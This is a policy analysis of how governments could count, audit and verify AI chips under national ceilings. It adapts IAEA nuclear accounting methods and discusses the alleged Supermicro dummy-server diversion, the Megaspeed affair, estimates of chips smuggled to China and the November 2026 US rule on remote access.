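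Software limits should therefore earn no credit, although a government may still want them for other reasons. The case for crediting permanent changes to the hardware is stronger. Chips contain tiny fuses that a maker can burn to disable parts of the processor, as it does at the factory when it sells partly faulty chips as slower models. If the maker took a chip back, burned the fuses and had a laboratory confirm the new speed, officials could register it as a slower model with a lower TPP. The laboratory can measure only the chip's current speed, so the maker would also have to show that nobody could bypass the fuses. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe offers a cautious model, since it let states convert a limited number of tanks into bulldozers and other civilian vehicles.

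### Decision table

The table applies to a ceiling on chips in place, with each chip counted in the balance of the company that runs it. The entries are the same under a net count, except that the country gets no credit for destroyed chips. A gross count never gives credit.

| Event | Evidence that should suffice | Country total | Company balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale within the country | Matching reports from seller and buyer, with serial numbers | No change | Seller −1, buyer +1 |
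| Sale and leaseback | Lease listing serial numbers | No change | No change |
| Lease end or insolvency sale | Return note or liquidator's list, checked against the racks | No change | Old operator −1, new holder +1 |
| Resale to a country that keeps a count | Export record, confirmed arrival, and a later identity and location check | −1 | Seller −1 |
| Resale to a country that keeps no count | None | No change | No change |
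| Move to the owner's site abroad | Export record, independent confirmation of arrival, and a location check | −1 (other country +1) | No change |
| Import of a used chip | Serial number and last holder | +1 | Buyer +1 |
| Move into another server | Owner's report and an identity check | No change | No change |
| Processor moved to another board | Workshop's report with both boards' serial numbers | No change | No change |
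| Gaming card rebuilt as an AI chip | Workshop's report or an inspection | +1 if it meets the definition | Holder +1 |
| Processor and memory shredded | Identity check beforehand, independent witness, fragments of 30 mm² or less | −1 | −1 |
| Recycling certificate alone | Not sufficient | No change | No change |
| Speed cut by software or firmware | None | No change | No change |
| Speed cut permanently by the maker | Maker's record, laboratory test, and proof that nobody can undo the change | Same chip, lower TPP | Same chip, lower TPP |

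## Auditing the count, and the assumptions that fail for chips

Most reports in a chip register come from companies that own, sell or repair the chips. An audit checks those reports against the hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carried out its first field inspection in 1962, has the most developed method for this kind of audit. It uses the method to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its bookkeeping suits chips well, but its inspections depend on facts about uranium and plutonium that often aren't true of chips.

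### The nuclear balance applied to chips

The agency divides nuclear sites into accounting areas. The operator of each area takes stock at intervals, usually once a year according to Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department. In its glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022) gives the balance as:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock counted at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded stock and the counted stock.

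A data centre could be one accounting area. If it starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 1,500 and ships out 600, its book inventory is 10,900. If inspectors find 10,860, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 chips.

A gap is easier to interpret for chips than for plutonium. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid cannot measure it exactly, so the agency expects some MUF. At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, the expected uncertainty for plutonium (one standard deviation) is 1%. On 800 kilograms that is 8 kilograms, which the agency considers roughly enough for a bomb, so ordinary measurement error could hide a serious theft. MUF should be zero for items that operators can count, such as fuel assemblies, and any other result calls for an investigation. Chips are countable, so the data centre has to explain all 40.

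Even if MUF is zero, inspectors have to match serial numbers, because unrecorded chips may have taken the place of missing ones.

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Chips have no such physical threshold, because a developer with fewer chips can train the same model over a longer time. Officials would have to base a figure on the ceiling's purpose. The thresholds in the 2025 draft treaty (16 H100-equivalents) and the November 2026 US rule (about 758 H100s) show how widely that figure could vary. An audit designed to find 16 missing chips needs far more checks than one designed to find 758.

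Inspectors also have to find a loss in time to act on it. The agency estimates that a state would need 7–10 days to turn diverted plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match this conversion time.

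Diverted chips need no conversion, but a large training run takes time, which gives officials a comparable deadline. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two months on 50,000 missing H100s and eight years on 1,000. An annual stocktake would therefore be too slow to catch a very large diversion in time but quick enough for a small one, unless the missing chips were combined with others elsewhere. If the concern is the use of finished models, there is hardly any delay, because a chip can run one as soon as someone installs it.

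### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to examine every chip. The agency's sampling formula, written here with d for the number missing, is:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of chips on the list, n is the number to check, and β is the accepted chance of detecting none of the missing chips. If inspectors check n of N chips at random, the sample leaves out any given missing chip with probability 1 − n/N, and all d missing chips with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

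For 10,000 chips and β = 0.05, the result is about 295 checks if 100 chips are missing and about 2,590 if only 10 are. The table rounds up to whole chips, as the agency does.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | 228 | 296 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,057 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

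The agency's standard levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, so 95% is a demanding target. At that level, 40 checks would be enough to find a gap of 758 chips, but finding a gap of 16 would take 1,708 checks.

A larger stock requires few additional checks if the share of missing chips stays the same. If 1% of a million chips are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But a government that wants to detect a fixed number of missing chips needs more checks as the stock grows. If 100 chips are missing from a million, the same 95% chance requires about 29,500 checks.

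The formula holds only if the list is complete, because inspectors can't sample a chip that nobody recorded. They also have to choose individual chips at random across the whole stock. Suppose the 10,000 chips are split evenly among ten data centres and all 100 missing ones belong to the same site. Inspectors who pick two sites at random and check for all 2,000 chips listed there have only a 20% chance of finding the gap. Choosing 296 chips at random from all ten sites gives a 95% chance, with far fewer checks but more travel. The chips also have to stay where they are during the audit, or inspectors may see the same chip at two sites.

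Finally, the inspector has to recognise a false item when checking it. If a check exposes a false item with probability q, the chance that d checks find at least one of n false items among N chips is about 1 − (1 − qn/N)^d. With 295 checks and 100 false items among 10,000 chips, this chance falls from 95% if q is one to 77% if q is a half, 26% if q is a tenth, and zero if q is zero, even if the inspector checks every chip.

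### The dummy-server case

A US criminal case shows how much depends on this last condition. In March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a US server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The indictment does not name the maker, but press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which is not a defendant.

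Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes. To deceive Supermicro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to be storing the real machines.

Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. TechRadar reports from the indictment that the person responsible for the audit was allegedly away from the site, at entertainment the buyer had paid for, and received photographs and videos of the replicas from Sun. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect. BIS then put a hold on the buyer's shipments. BIS had already told Supermicro that the buyer was diverting its orders, so its suspicion apparently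 came from evidence other than a count.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. At the time of Sun's plea, Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November and Chang was still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea makes the account more credible but does not prove the charges against the other two men. Supermicro said the alleged conduct breached its policies and that it had a "robust compliance program", Fortune (2026) reports.

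If the allegations are right, there were replicas throughout the warehouse, so a larger sample would not have helped the August audit. An auditor who could recognise a replica would have needed to examine only one server. Auditors who relied on photographs and labels could have checked the entire stock without finding a fault.

The audits also came late. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The company's audit followed about three months later, and the government's inspection about seven months later.

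### Proving that the hardware is real

Nuclear inspectors must also verify an item's identity. The agency's glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to conceal a diversion, and its inspectors measure radiation to check that an assembly's contents match its label. For chips, the identity keys described earlier deal with much of this problem, but only if the chip has a key and is running.

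A challenge test goes further by making the hardware compute:

1. On the day of the visit, the inspector picks servers at random from the register.
2. Each chip receives a new problem that needs a known amount of arithmetic and memory.
3. The chip signs its answer with its identity key.
4. The inspector checks the answer and the time it took.

A replica cannot return an answer, and a slower chip returns one late. For a problem of 10¹⁷ operations at 16 bits, an H100 needs at least 101 seconds and an H20 at least 676. The January 2026 rule requires a similar laboratory test of chips before they leave for China, but none after delivery.

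A few tests can be enough to detect large-scale substitution. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, switching on five at random would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one. But a warehouse may not have enough power or cooling to run the servers. The chips in an eight-H100 server can draw 5.6 kilowatts, so inspectors might need a test bench or a nearby data centre.

A correct answer also proves only that some sufficiently fast hardware produced it, so the inspector has to confirm that the answer came from the machine in the rack. Identity keys do this best, but Nvidia's current tool cannot cryptographically confirm an H200. For those chips, inspectors would need to control the test connection and physically examine the server.

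Operators will have a fair objection to testing machines in use, because removing one server can stop a training run that depends on thousands of chips working together. Inspectors could wait for a planned pause, but the operator would then have some influence over when the test happens. Spare servers are easier to test, but inspectors would learn little about the rest from a sample of only spares.

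Seals can reduce the need for repeated tests. Once inspectors have verified a server, they close it with a seal that shows if it has been opened, and at the next visit they check the seal. The agency does this with some reactor cores between stocktakes. The method would suit chips in storage, but working servers need repairs. If 9% of chips fail permanently each year (the rate assumed earlier) and failures are independent, about 53% of eight-chip servers will have at least one dead chip within a year. Technicians would have to break more than half the seals to make repairs, and inspectors would have to test those servers again.

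An audit also has to detect partial losses. A server with only six of its eight chips still starts up and has the right label on its case. The agency calls this a partial defect and designs different measurements for it than for a missing item. To detect one in a server, either a challenge test has to reach all eight chips at once or an inspector has to open the case.

### Signatures outside the building

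Inspectors can measure the radiation from nuclear material or the heat that plutonium produces, and they can swipe surfaces for traces of past nuclear work. A chip in a box, by contrast, emits nothing distinctive. A running chip gives off heat and electrical noise, but so do other computers.

Electricity records are the usual substitute, but they are better for detecting large sites than small gaps in the count. If 100 of 10,000 SXM H100s disappear, the load at full power falls by 70 kilowatts, or 1%, which ordinary changes in workload would easily hide.

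An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips would be easier to notice, because its owner would need 7 megawatts of power and a large cooling system. Grid connections and transformer orders would leave records with other companies. Inspectors could use those records to decide where to look, but a factory or a cryptocurrency mine may use just as much power. Sixteen H100s need only 11.2 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. If officials set the significant quantity that low, they can't rely on outside signs such as power use.

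Power records also can't test an owner's claim that chips are in storage, as in the dummy-server case, since an honest warehouse would have a low electricity bill too. The claim itself deserves more suspicion, because at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, an owner who leaves 10,000 chips idle forgoes about $14.4 million a month. A company may have a good reason to store them, such as a construction delay, but officials should ask for it and visit early.

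### Reports from people with an interest

The IAEA's system begins with the operator's own books, but a national authority also keeps accounts, and the agency compares shipments with receipts from other sites. When deciding how much to inspect, the agency considers how independent the operator is of the national authority.

Chip reports often lack that independence. Both sides of a sale may want it to go through, because the seller earns revenue and the buyer gets scarce hardware. Two-sided entry cannot detect collusion. In the dummy-server case, the alleged conspiracy included people on the seller's side and executives of the buyer, so their reports would have matched. The seller's compliance department was supposed to provide a separate check, but one commentator, Rybicki, told Fortune (2026) that it apparently failed to detect a "pretty sophisticated scheme".

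Purchase records are a partial remedy, since banks, carriers, insurers and customs services each hold some of the evidence and have different interests. Inspectors can compare the number of servers on an invoice with the weight on a freight bill and the value on an insurance policy. But these records are much better at showing that a purchase took place than at showing where the goods are now. The alleged scheme began with real orders for real servers, so the invoices would have looked normal. Insurance and freight records from after the first delivery would probably have revealed more.

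Inspectors also need to be independent of the people who gain from a clean result. An auditor paid by the seller has some reason not to offend a large customer. A government could require sellers to rotate auditors or let BIS choose them, with the seller still paying. Neither measure guarantees a careful inspection, so BIS would also have to repeat some audits itself.

### Losses and changing speed

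In nuclear accounting, "MUF tuners" are entries, such as waste and discards, that an operator could use to make the books balance after a diversion if nobody verified them. Reports of failed chips could serve the same purpose under a rule like the 2025 attrition clause, which did not explicitly require proof.

Chip failures are routine, whereas large losses of fuel assemblies would be extraordinary. At the assumed failure rate of 9%, a stock of 10,000 chips produces 900 failure reports a year, so an auditor cannot treat each one as suspicious.

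Officials can sample the failures instead. If owners have to keep dead chips until an inspector releases them, checking 27 of the 900 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false report when 100 are false. If only 10 are false, the same chance requires 233 checks. The maker can confirm failures among the chips it has already taken back. Nobody can examine chips that owners report as stolen or lost, which is another reason not to restore allowance for them automatically.

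Nuclear material changes predictably. Half of any plutonium-241 decays in 14.35 years, for example, and accountants can adjust for it. A chip's measured speed is harder to predict because it varies with temperature, power limits and software, while the TPP in its register entry is a fixed rating. A slow answer to a challenge may therefore mean either that the owner has substituted a weaker chip or that the original chip is running in a hot room.

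Inspectors can allow some tolerance, but a tolerance of 25% would let a PCIe H100 pass for the faster SXM version. Only a memory test can distinguish an H100 from an H200, because the two have the same total processing performance (TPP).

A strict test will produce false alarms by failing some genuine chips. If 1% of genuine chips fail, 296 checks will produce about three false alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the audit at 1%, the test could fail no more than about one genuine chip in 29,500, which is probably unrealistic for a single timed test. Inspectors should repeat a failed test under controlled conditions before they accuse anyone, and the owner should not be able to move the server in the meantime.

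### Inspectors and access

BIS visits foreign buyers to conduct end-use checks, either before officials grant a licence or after the goods have arrived. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Of these, 1,786 took place after a shipment and 54 before a licence. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks.

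That is an average of 25 checks per country across all controlled products, not only AI chips. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects twice a year would take 234 checks, or 13% of BIS's worldwide total of post-shipment checks.

The staff needed for one country would still be modest. If each visit includes 296 ten-minute chip tests, enough to find a 1% gap at a large site, one inspector working eight-hour days would need about six days per visit. All 234 visits would take about 1,440 person-days, or about five person-years on the IAEA's convention of 300 days per person-year. Travel and reports would add to this, and testing several chips at once would reduce it. For comparison, under the IAEA's standard agreement, the cap on routine inspections of a single facility with substantial amounts of plutonium is at least 450 person-days a year.

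BIS would struggle to spare even those people now. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. For fiscal 2027, the administration has asked to add 370 enforcement posts and raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term workforce plan. More posts would help only if BIS assigned some of them to chip counts and hired people who can run hardware tests.

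BIS would also have to choose some sites at random. An agency with few inspectors sensibly sends them where it suspects a problem, but such visits cannot support an estimate for the whole stock. For example, fewer than a third of the defence export checks that the State Department closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials pick cases with warning signs, so that share cannot be applied to all defence exports. BIS could keep most of its targeted visits and reserve a smaller number for the random sites.

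Unannounced visits make staging harder. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared the replicas before the Commerce Department's inspection, which they could do only because they knew it was coming. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it may carry out some routine inspections without notice. At fuel factories it combines short-notice visits with a "mailbox", to which the operator regularly files data on its stock before knowing whether an inspector will come. The operator therefore cannot adjust the figures to suit the visit. Data centres could file their inventories in the same way.

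How often inspectors need to visit depends on how long the evidence of a violation lasts. If chips are missing from a site for 60 days in a year, one visit on a random day has a 16% chance of falling within that period. Four visits raise the chance to 51% and twelve to 88%, assuming inspectors always notice the missing chips. Remote identity checks could cover the time between visits at much lower cost.

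Surprise inspections are difficult to arrange abroad, though. IAEA inspectors enter under agreements that states have accepted, while a BIS officer has no general right to enter a private building in another country. BIS can instead make future trade depend on cooperation. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* points out that when officers cannot complete a check, the exporter's ability to ship is reduced too. This gives sellers a reason to write access rights into their contracts. The threat of losing future trade has less effect on a buyer that already has all the chips it wants.

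Data centre operators also have to protect their customers' secrets. The IAEA handles this problem through "managed access", which lets a state shield sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do their work. In a data centre, inspectors could see serial numbers and the results of challenges without seeing any customer's model or data. The operator and the inspecting government would have to agree on the test software beforehand, since neither will want to run code that only the other side has examined.

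### Where chips are easier to audit

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in some ways. The count is exact, so an operator cannot attribute a discrepancy to measurement error. Chips don't get left behind in pipes and filters, as uranium and plutonium do in processing plants, and two chips cannot be blended into one. A reactor also produces new plutonium as it runs, which the agency has to estimate from operating records, whereas every additional chip in a data centre has to come from outside.

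The supply is also concentrated. Outside China, a handful of companies design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. If these companies give officials complete serial-number lists, auditors can start from a total that no buyer controls. A buyer would then find it hard to deny that a chip existed, though it could still hide what happened to the chip.

That advantage is much weaker for chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. To count those chips under a mutual cap, inspectors would need access to the factories as well as the data centres, and each government would have to let inspectors compare production records with the chips that leave the factory.

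## Chips the count misses: smuggled units and remote use

An auditor can check only the chips on a list. Smuggled chips are either unlisted or listed under the wrong country. Rented chips can be where the register shows them while a company in another country uses them remotely. Available estimates suggest that the numbers of smuggled and remotely used chips are both large enough to matter for a cap on China's chips.

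### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large lots from server makers and passing some of them on. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock these sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

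Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all chips smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's computing power. Both Epoch and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* convert chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed.

Epoch reached its figure by two methods. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which cover about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch lowers this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for undetected cases. The result depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that appear in known cases. If, for illustration, 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at Epoch's median detection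 rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

The second method starts with the sellers inside China. If 75 sellers each moved 1,600 chips a year, figures near the middle of Epoch's ranges for 2024, they would handle 120,000 chips annually. Epoch assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. Over the whole period, the two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

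Epoch compares its results with those of CNAS and a ChinaTalk analyst, Aqib Zakaria. The table uses Epoch's version of all three, in chips.

| Estimate | Year of smuggling | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

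The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because they are not fully independent. Zakaria built his 2025 estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch adapted its second method from CNAS. Epoch's first method depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for 89% of the alleged computing power. Epoch's 280,000 chips for 2025 have the computing power of 480,000 H100s because about half are from the faster Blackwell generation, so a ceiling in TPP would need a much larger allowance than a ceiling in chips.

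Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal within China, so a smuggler may have to deceive only the exporting side. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with such smuggling, but some of the servers may contain no AI chips. Customs services also often record imports by where goods were made and exports by where they are going, so a Malaysian server that travels through Singapore could appear in China's figures for this trade but not in Malaysia's.

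C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found further signs of diversion in six months of government documents. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and considers its count almost certainly too low.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, which Epoch converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to be Blackwells. That is more than twice what the 2025 US framework allocated to a country for three years.

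The gap does not by itself prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business", according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's complex ownership may include ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not show where the chips are.

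US agencies have moved at different speeds. Raj's *Explained* dates the investigation to 2024. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed then and that its officials were later criticized for inaction. Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore is also examining whether the company broke local law.

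On 23 November 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything under US export jurisdiction, and BIS presumes it will deny applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

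The affair also affected Nvidia's leadership, though these events do not establish where the 50,000 chips are. US officials accuse Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working with Chinese intelligence to target Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing rejects the claim, and she has not commented publicly. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting. President Trump, who had pressed for his return, said the government had no evidence that he had acted unlawfully.

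Until someone does, officials have to count them somewhere. If all 136,000 chips entered Malaysia and none has a recorded exit, a cautious Malaysian total should include every one. An estimate for China might also include up to 50,000 of them. Adding the two totals would count those chips twice, so a regional or worldwide total should include them only once, with their location marked as unresolved.

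### Adding an estimate to a ceiling

Suppose a country has 100,000 recorded chips under a ceiling of 120,000, and analysts estimate that it also has between 10,000 and 50,000 unrecorded ones. If officials count only the recorded chips, importers may buy 20,000 more. Once they allow for smuggling, that number depends on which estimate they use. The last two columns show how many chips the country would have in total once its recorded stock reached the new limit.

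| Allowance used | Estimated total now | Recorded chips permitted | Real total if 10,000 are unrecorded | Real total if 50,000 are unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (10,000) | 110,000 | 110,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| Middle (30,000) | 130,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| Upper (50,000) | 150,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

Using the lower figure would let honest importers buy 10,000 more chips, but the country could end up 40,000 over the ceiling. Using the upper figure would guarantee that the country eventually complies, if the estimate is sound. But companies that broke no rule could import nothing, not even replacements, until the recorded count fell by 30,000. At the 9% annual failure rate assumed earlier, that would take nearly four years. Some companies would probably turn to smugglers in the meantime, which would raise the next estimate and cut the lawful allowance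 again.

With the middle figure, the freeze lasts a little over a year. But "middle" needs to be defined, because smuggling estimates usually have a long upper tail, which puts the median below the midpoint. Epoch's median, for example, is 660,000, while the midpoint of its range is 945,000. If the median in this example were 22,400, the country would be only 2,400 over the ceiling instead of 10,000.

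A reasonable compromise would be to set the allowance for new chips using the median, fix it for a year, and keep permitting replacements for recorded chips that owners return or destroy. Officials could hold back some of the remaining allowance while the range is wide and release it as the evidence improves, so honest importers would gain from a better register. If investigators can trace missing chips to a particular buyer or distributor, the loss should come out of that company's allowance, not everyone's.

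The adjustment should appear on its own line, because the recorded figure can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes an April 2026 correction to its count of chips by owner. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category, which inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. That error was larger than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, which it added to the same count two weeks later.

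An allowance for smuggled chips could substantially change the 2026 ceiling on sales to China. Epoch's median estimate equals 78% of the 850,000 H200s that CNAS calculated as the limit, with a range of 34% to 188%. However, the 50% test relies on exports that exporters can document, so in practice BIS would leave smuggled chips out.

### Computing power without a shipment

Even if officials found all of Megaspeed's chips in its data centres, they would still have to find out who had been using them. A customer who rents a chip gets its computing power, but the chip's holder and location stay the same, so there is no change to record in a register.

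Users may not need a network connection to use chips abroad. Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on servers there and take the models home without moving any chips across a border.

Remote use of chips grew as Washington restricted sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced US chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Chinese companies could not buy the chips but apparently could rent time on them in these neighbouring countries.

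The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, or one unit of computing power abroad for every three at home. Epoch's figures imply that China had a stock of about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, Chinese companies would be using about 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad, close to the median smuggling estimate. The number for late 2026 would be higher if China's domestic stock has grown by then.

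*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. That is a loose upper bound on Chinese use, because customers everywhere compete for the same chips.

A ceiling could count computing power by user instead of by location:

computing power available = chips in the country − chips rented to foreigners + chips rented abroad

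If a country has 100,000 chips and rents out 10,000 of them to foreign customers, while its companies rent 30,000 located abroad, those companies can use 120,000. Each chip still counts once worldwide if both countries record the rental. But rentals can change by the hour, so officials would need averages from cloud companies' billing records.

It seems better to publish this total beside the count of physical chips than to merge the two. A supplier can end a rental in a crisis but cannot take back a chip it has sold. The CNAS commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* argues for rental over sales. A single ceiling that treated rentals and sales alike would remove any incentive to choose rental.

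### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS argues in it that rented computing power could help companies train and run models for military and intelligence purposes, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since those companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves.

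The main control covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

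Because the control applies to a shipment or a later change in use abroad, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. A full count of China's remote computing power would also have to include those chips.

Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The control also covers intermediaries that train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it simply by paying a Singapore firm to rent the chips and do the training.

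Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show users, are exempt only if they are used exclusively for recommendations and do not generate new content. Officials cannot verify this by counting chips, because the same hardware can recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. They would need evidence about what the hardware is running.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This applies whoever will use the chips, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. That exception depends on monthly reports, according to Katten. When reviewing applications, officials consider how well the destination enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion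 with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

These licences would give BIS a better but still incomplete record of chips entering the five countries. The record would not include chips already there. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

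The Federal Register text of the January 2026 rule addresses the same problem inside China by requiring buyers to screen their remote users. Without that requirement, a licensed buyer in Shanghai could rent its H200s to a company that BIS would never have approved.

### How the threshold adds up

The threshold limits the computing power that one data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to a restricted company, but it doesn't cap the total the company can rent.

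| Arrangement | H100s rented | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One company rents 758 from one data centre | 758 | Yes |
| One company rents 700 from each of ten unconnected data centres | 7,000 | Apparently not |
| One company rents the same 7,000 and the ten sites share its workload | 7,000 | Yes, if BIS treats the sites as linked |
| Twenty unrelated companies each rent 500 from one data centre | 10,000 | Unclear |
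| One company rents 758 from one data centre for a single day | 758 | Apparently yes |

The difference between the second and third rows matters most for training. Katten describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites working on one training run could meet that description, but ten sites each running a separate copy of a finished model probably would not. The threshold may restrict training more effectively than it restricts everyday use of models. But each operator sees only its own contract and may not know that a customer has connected its site to others.

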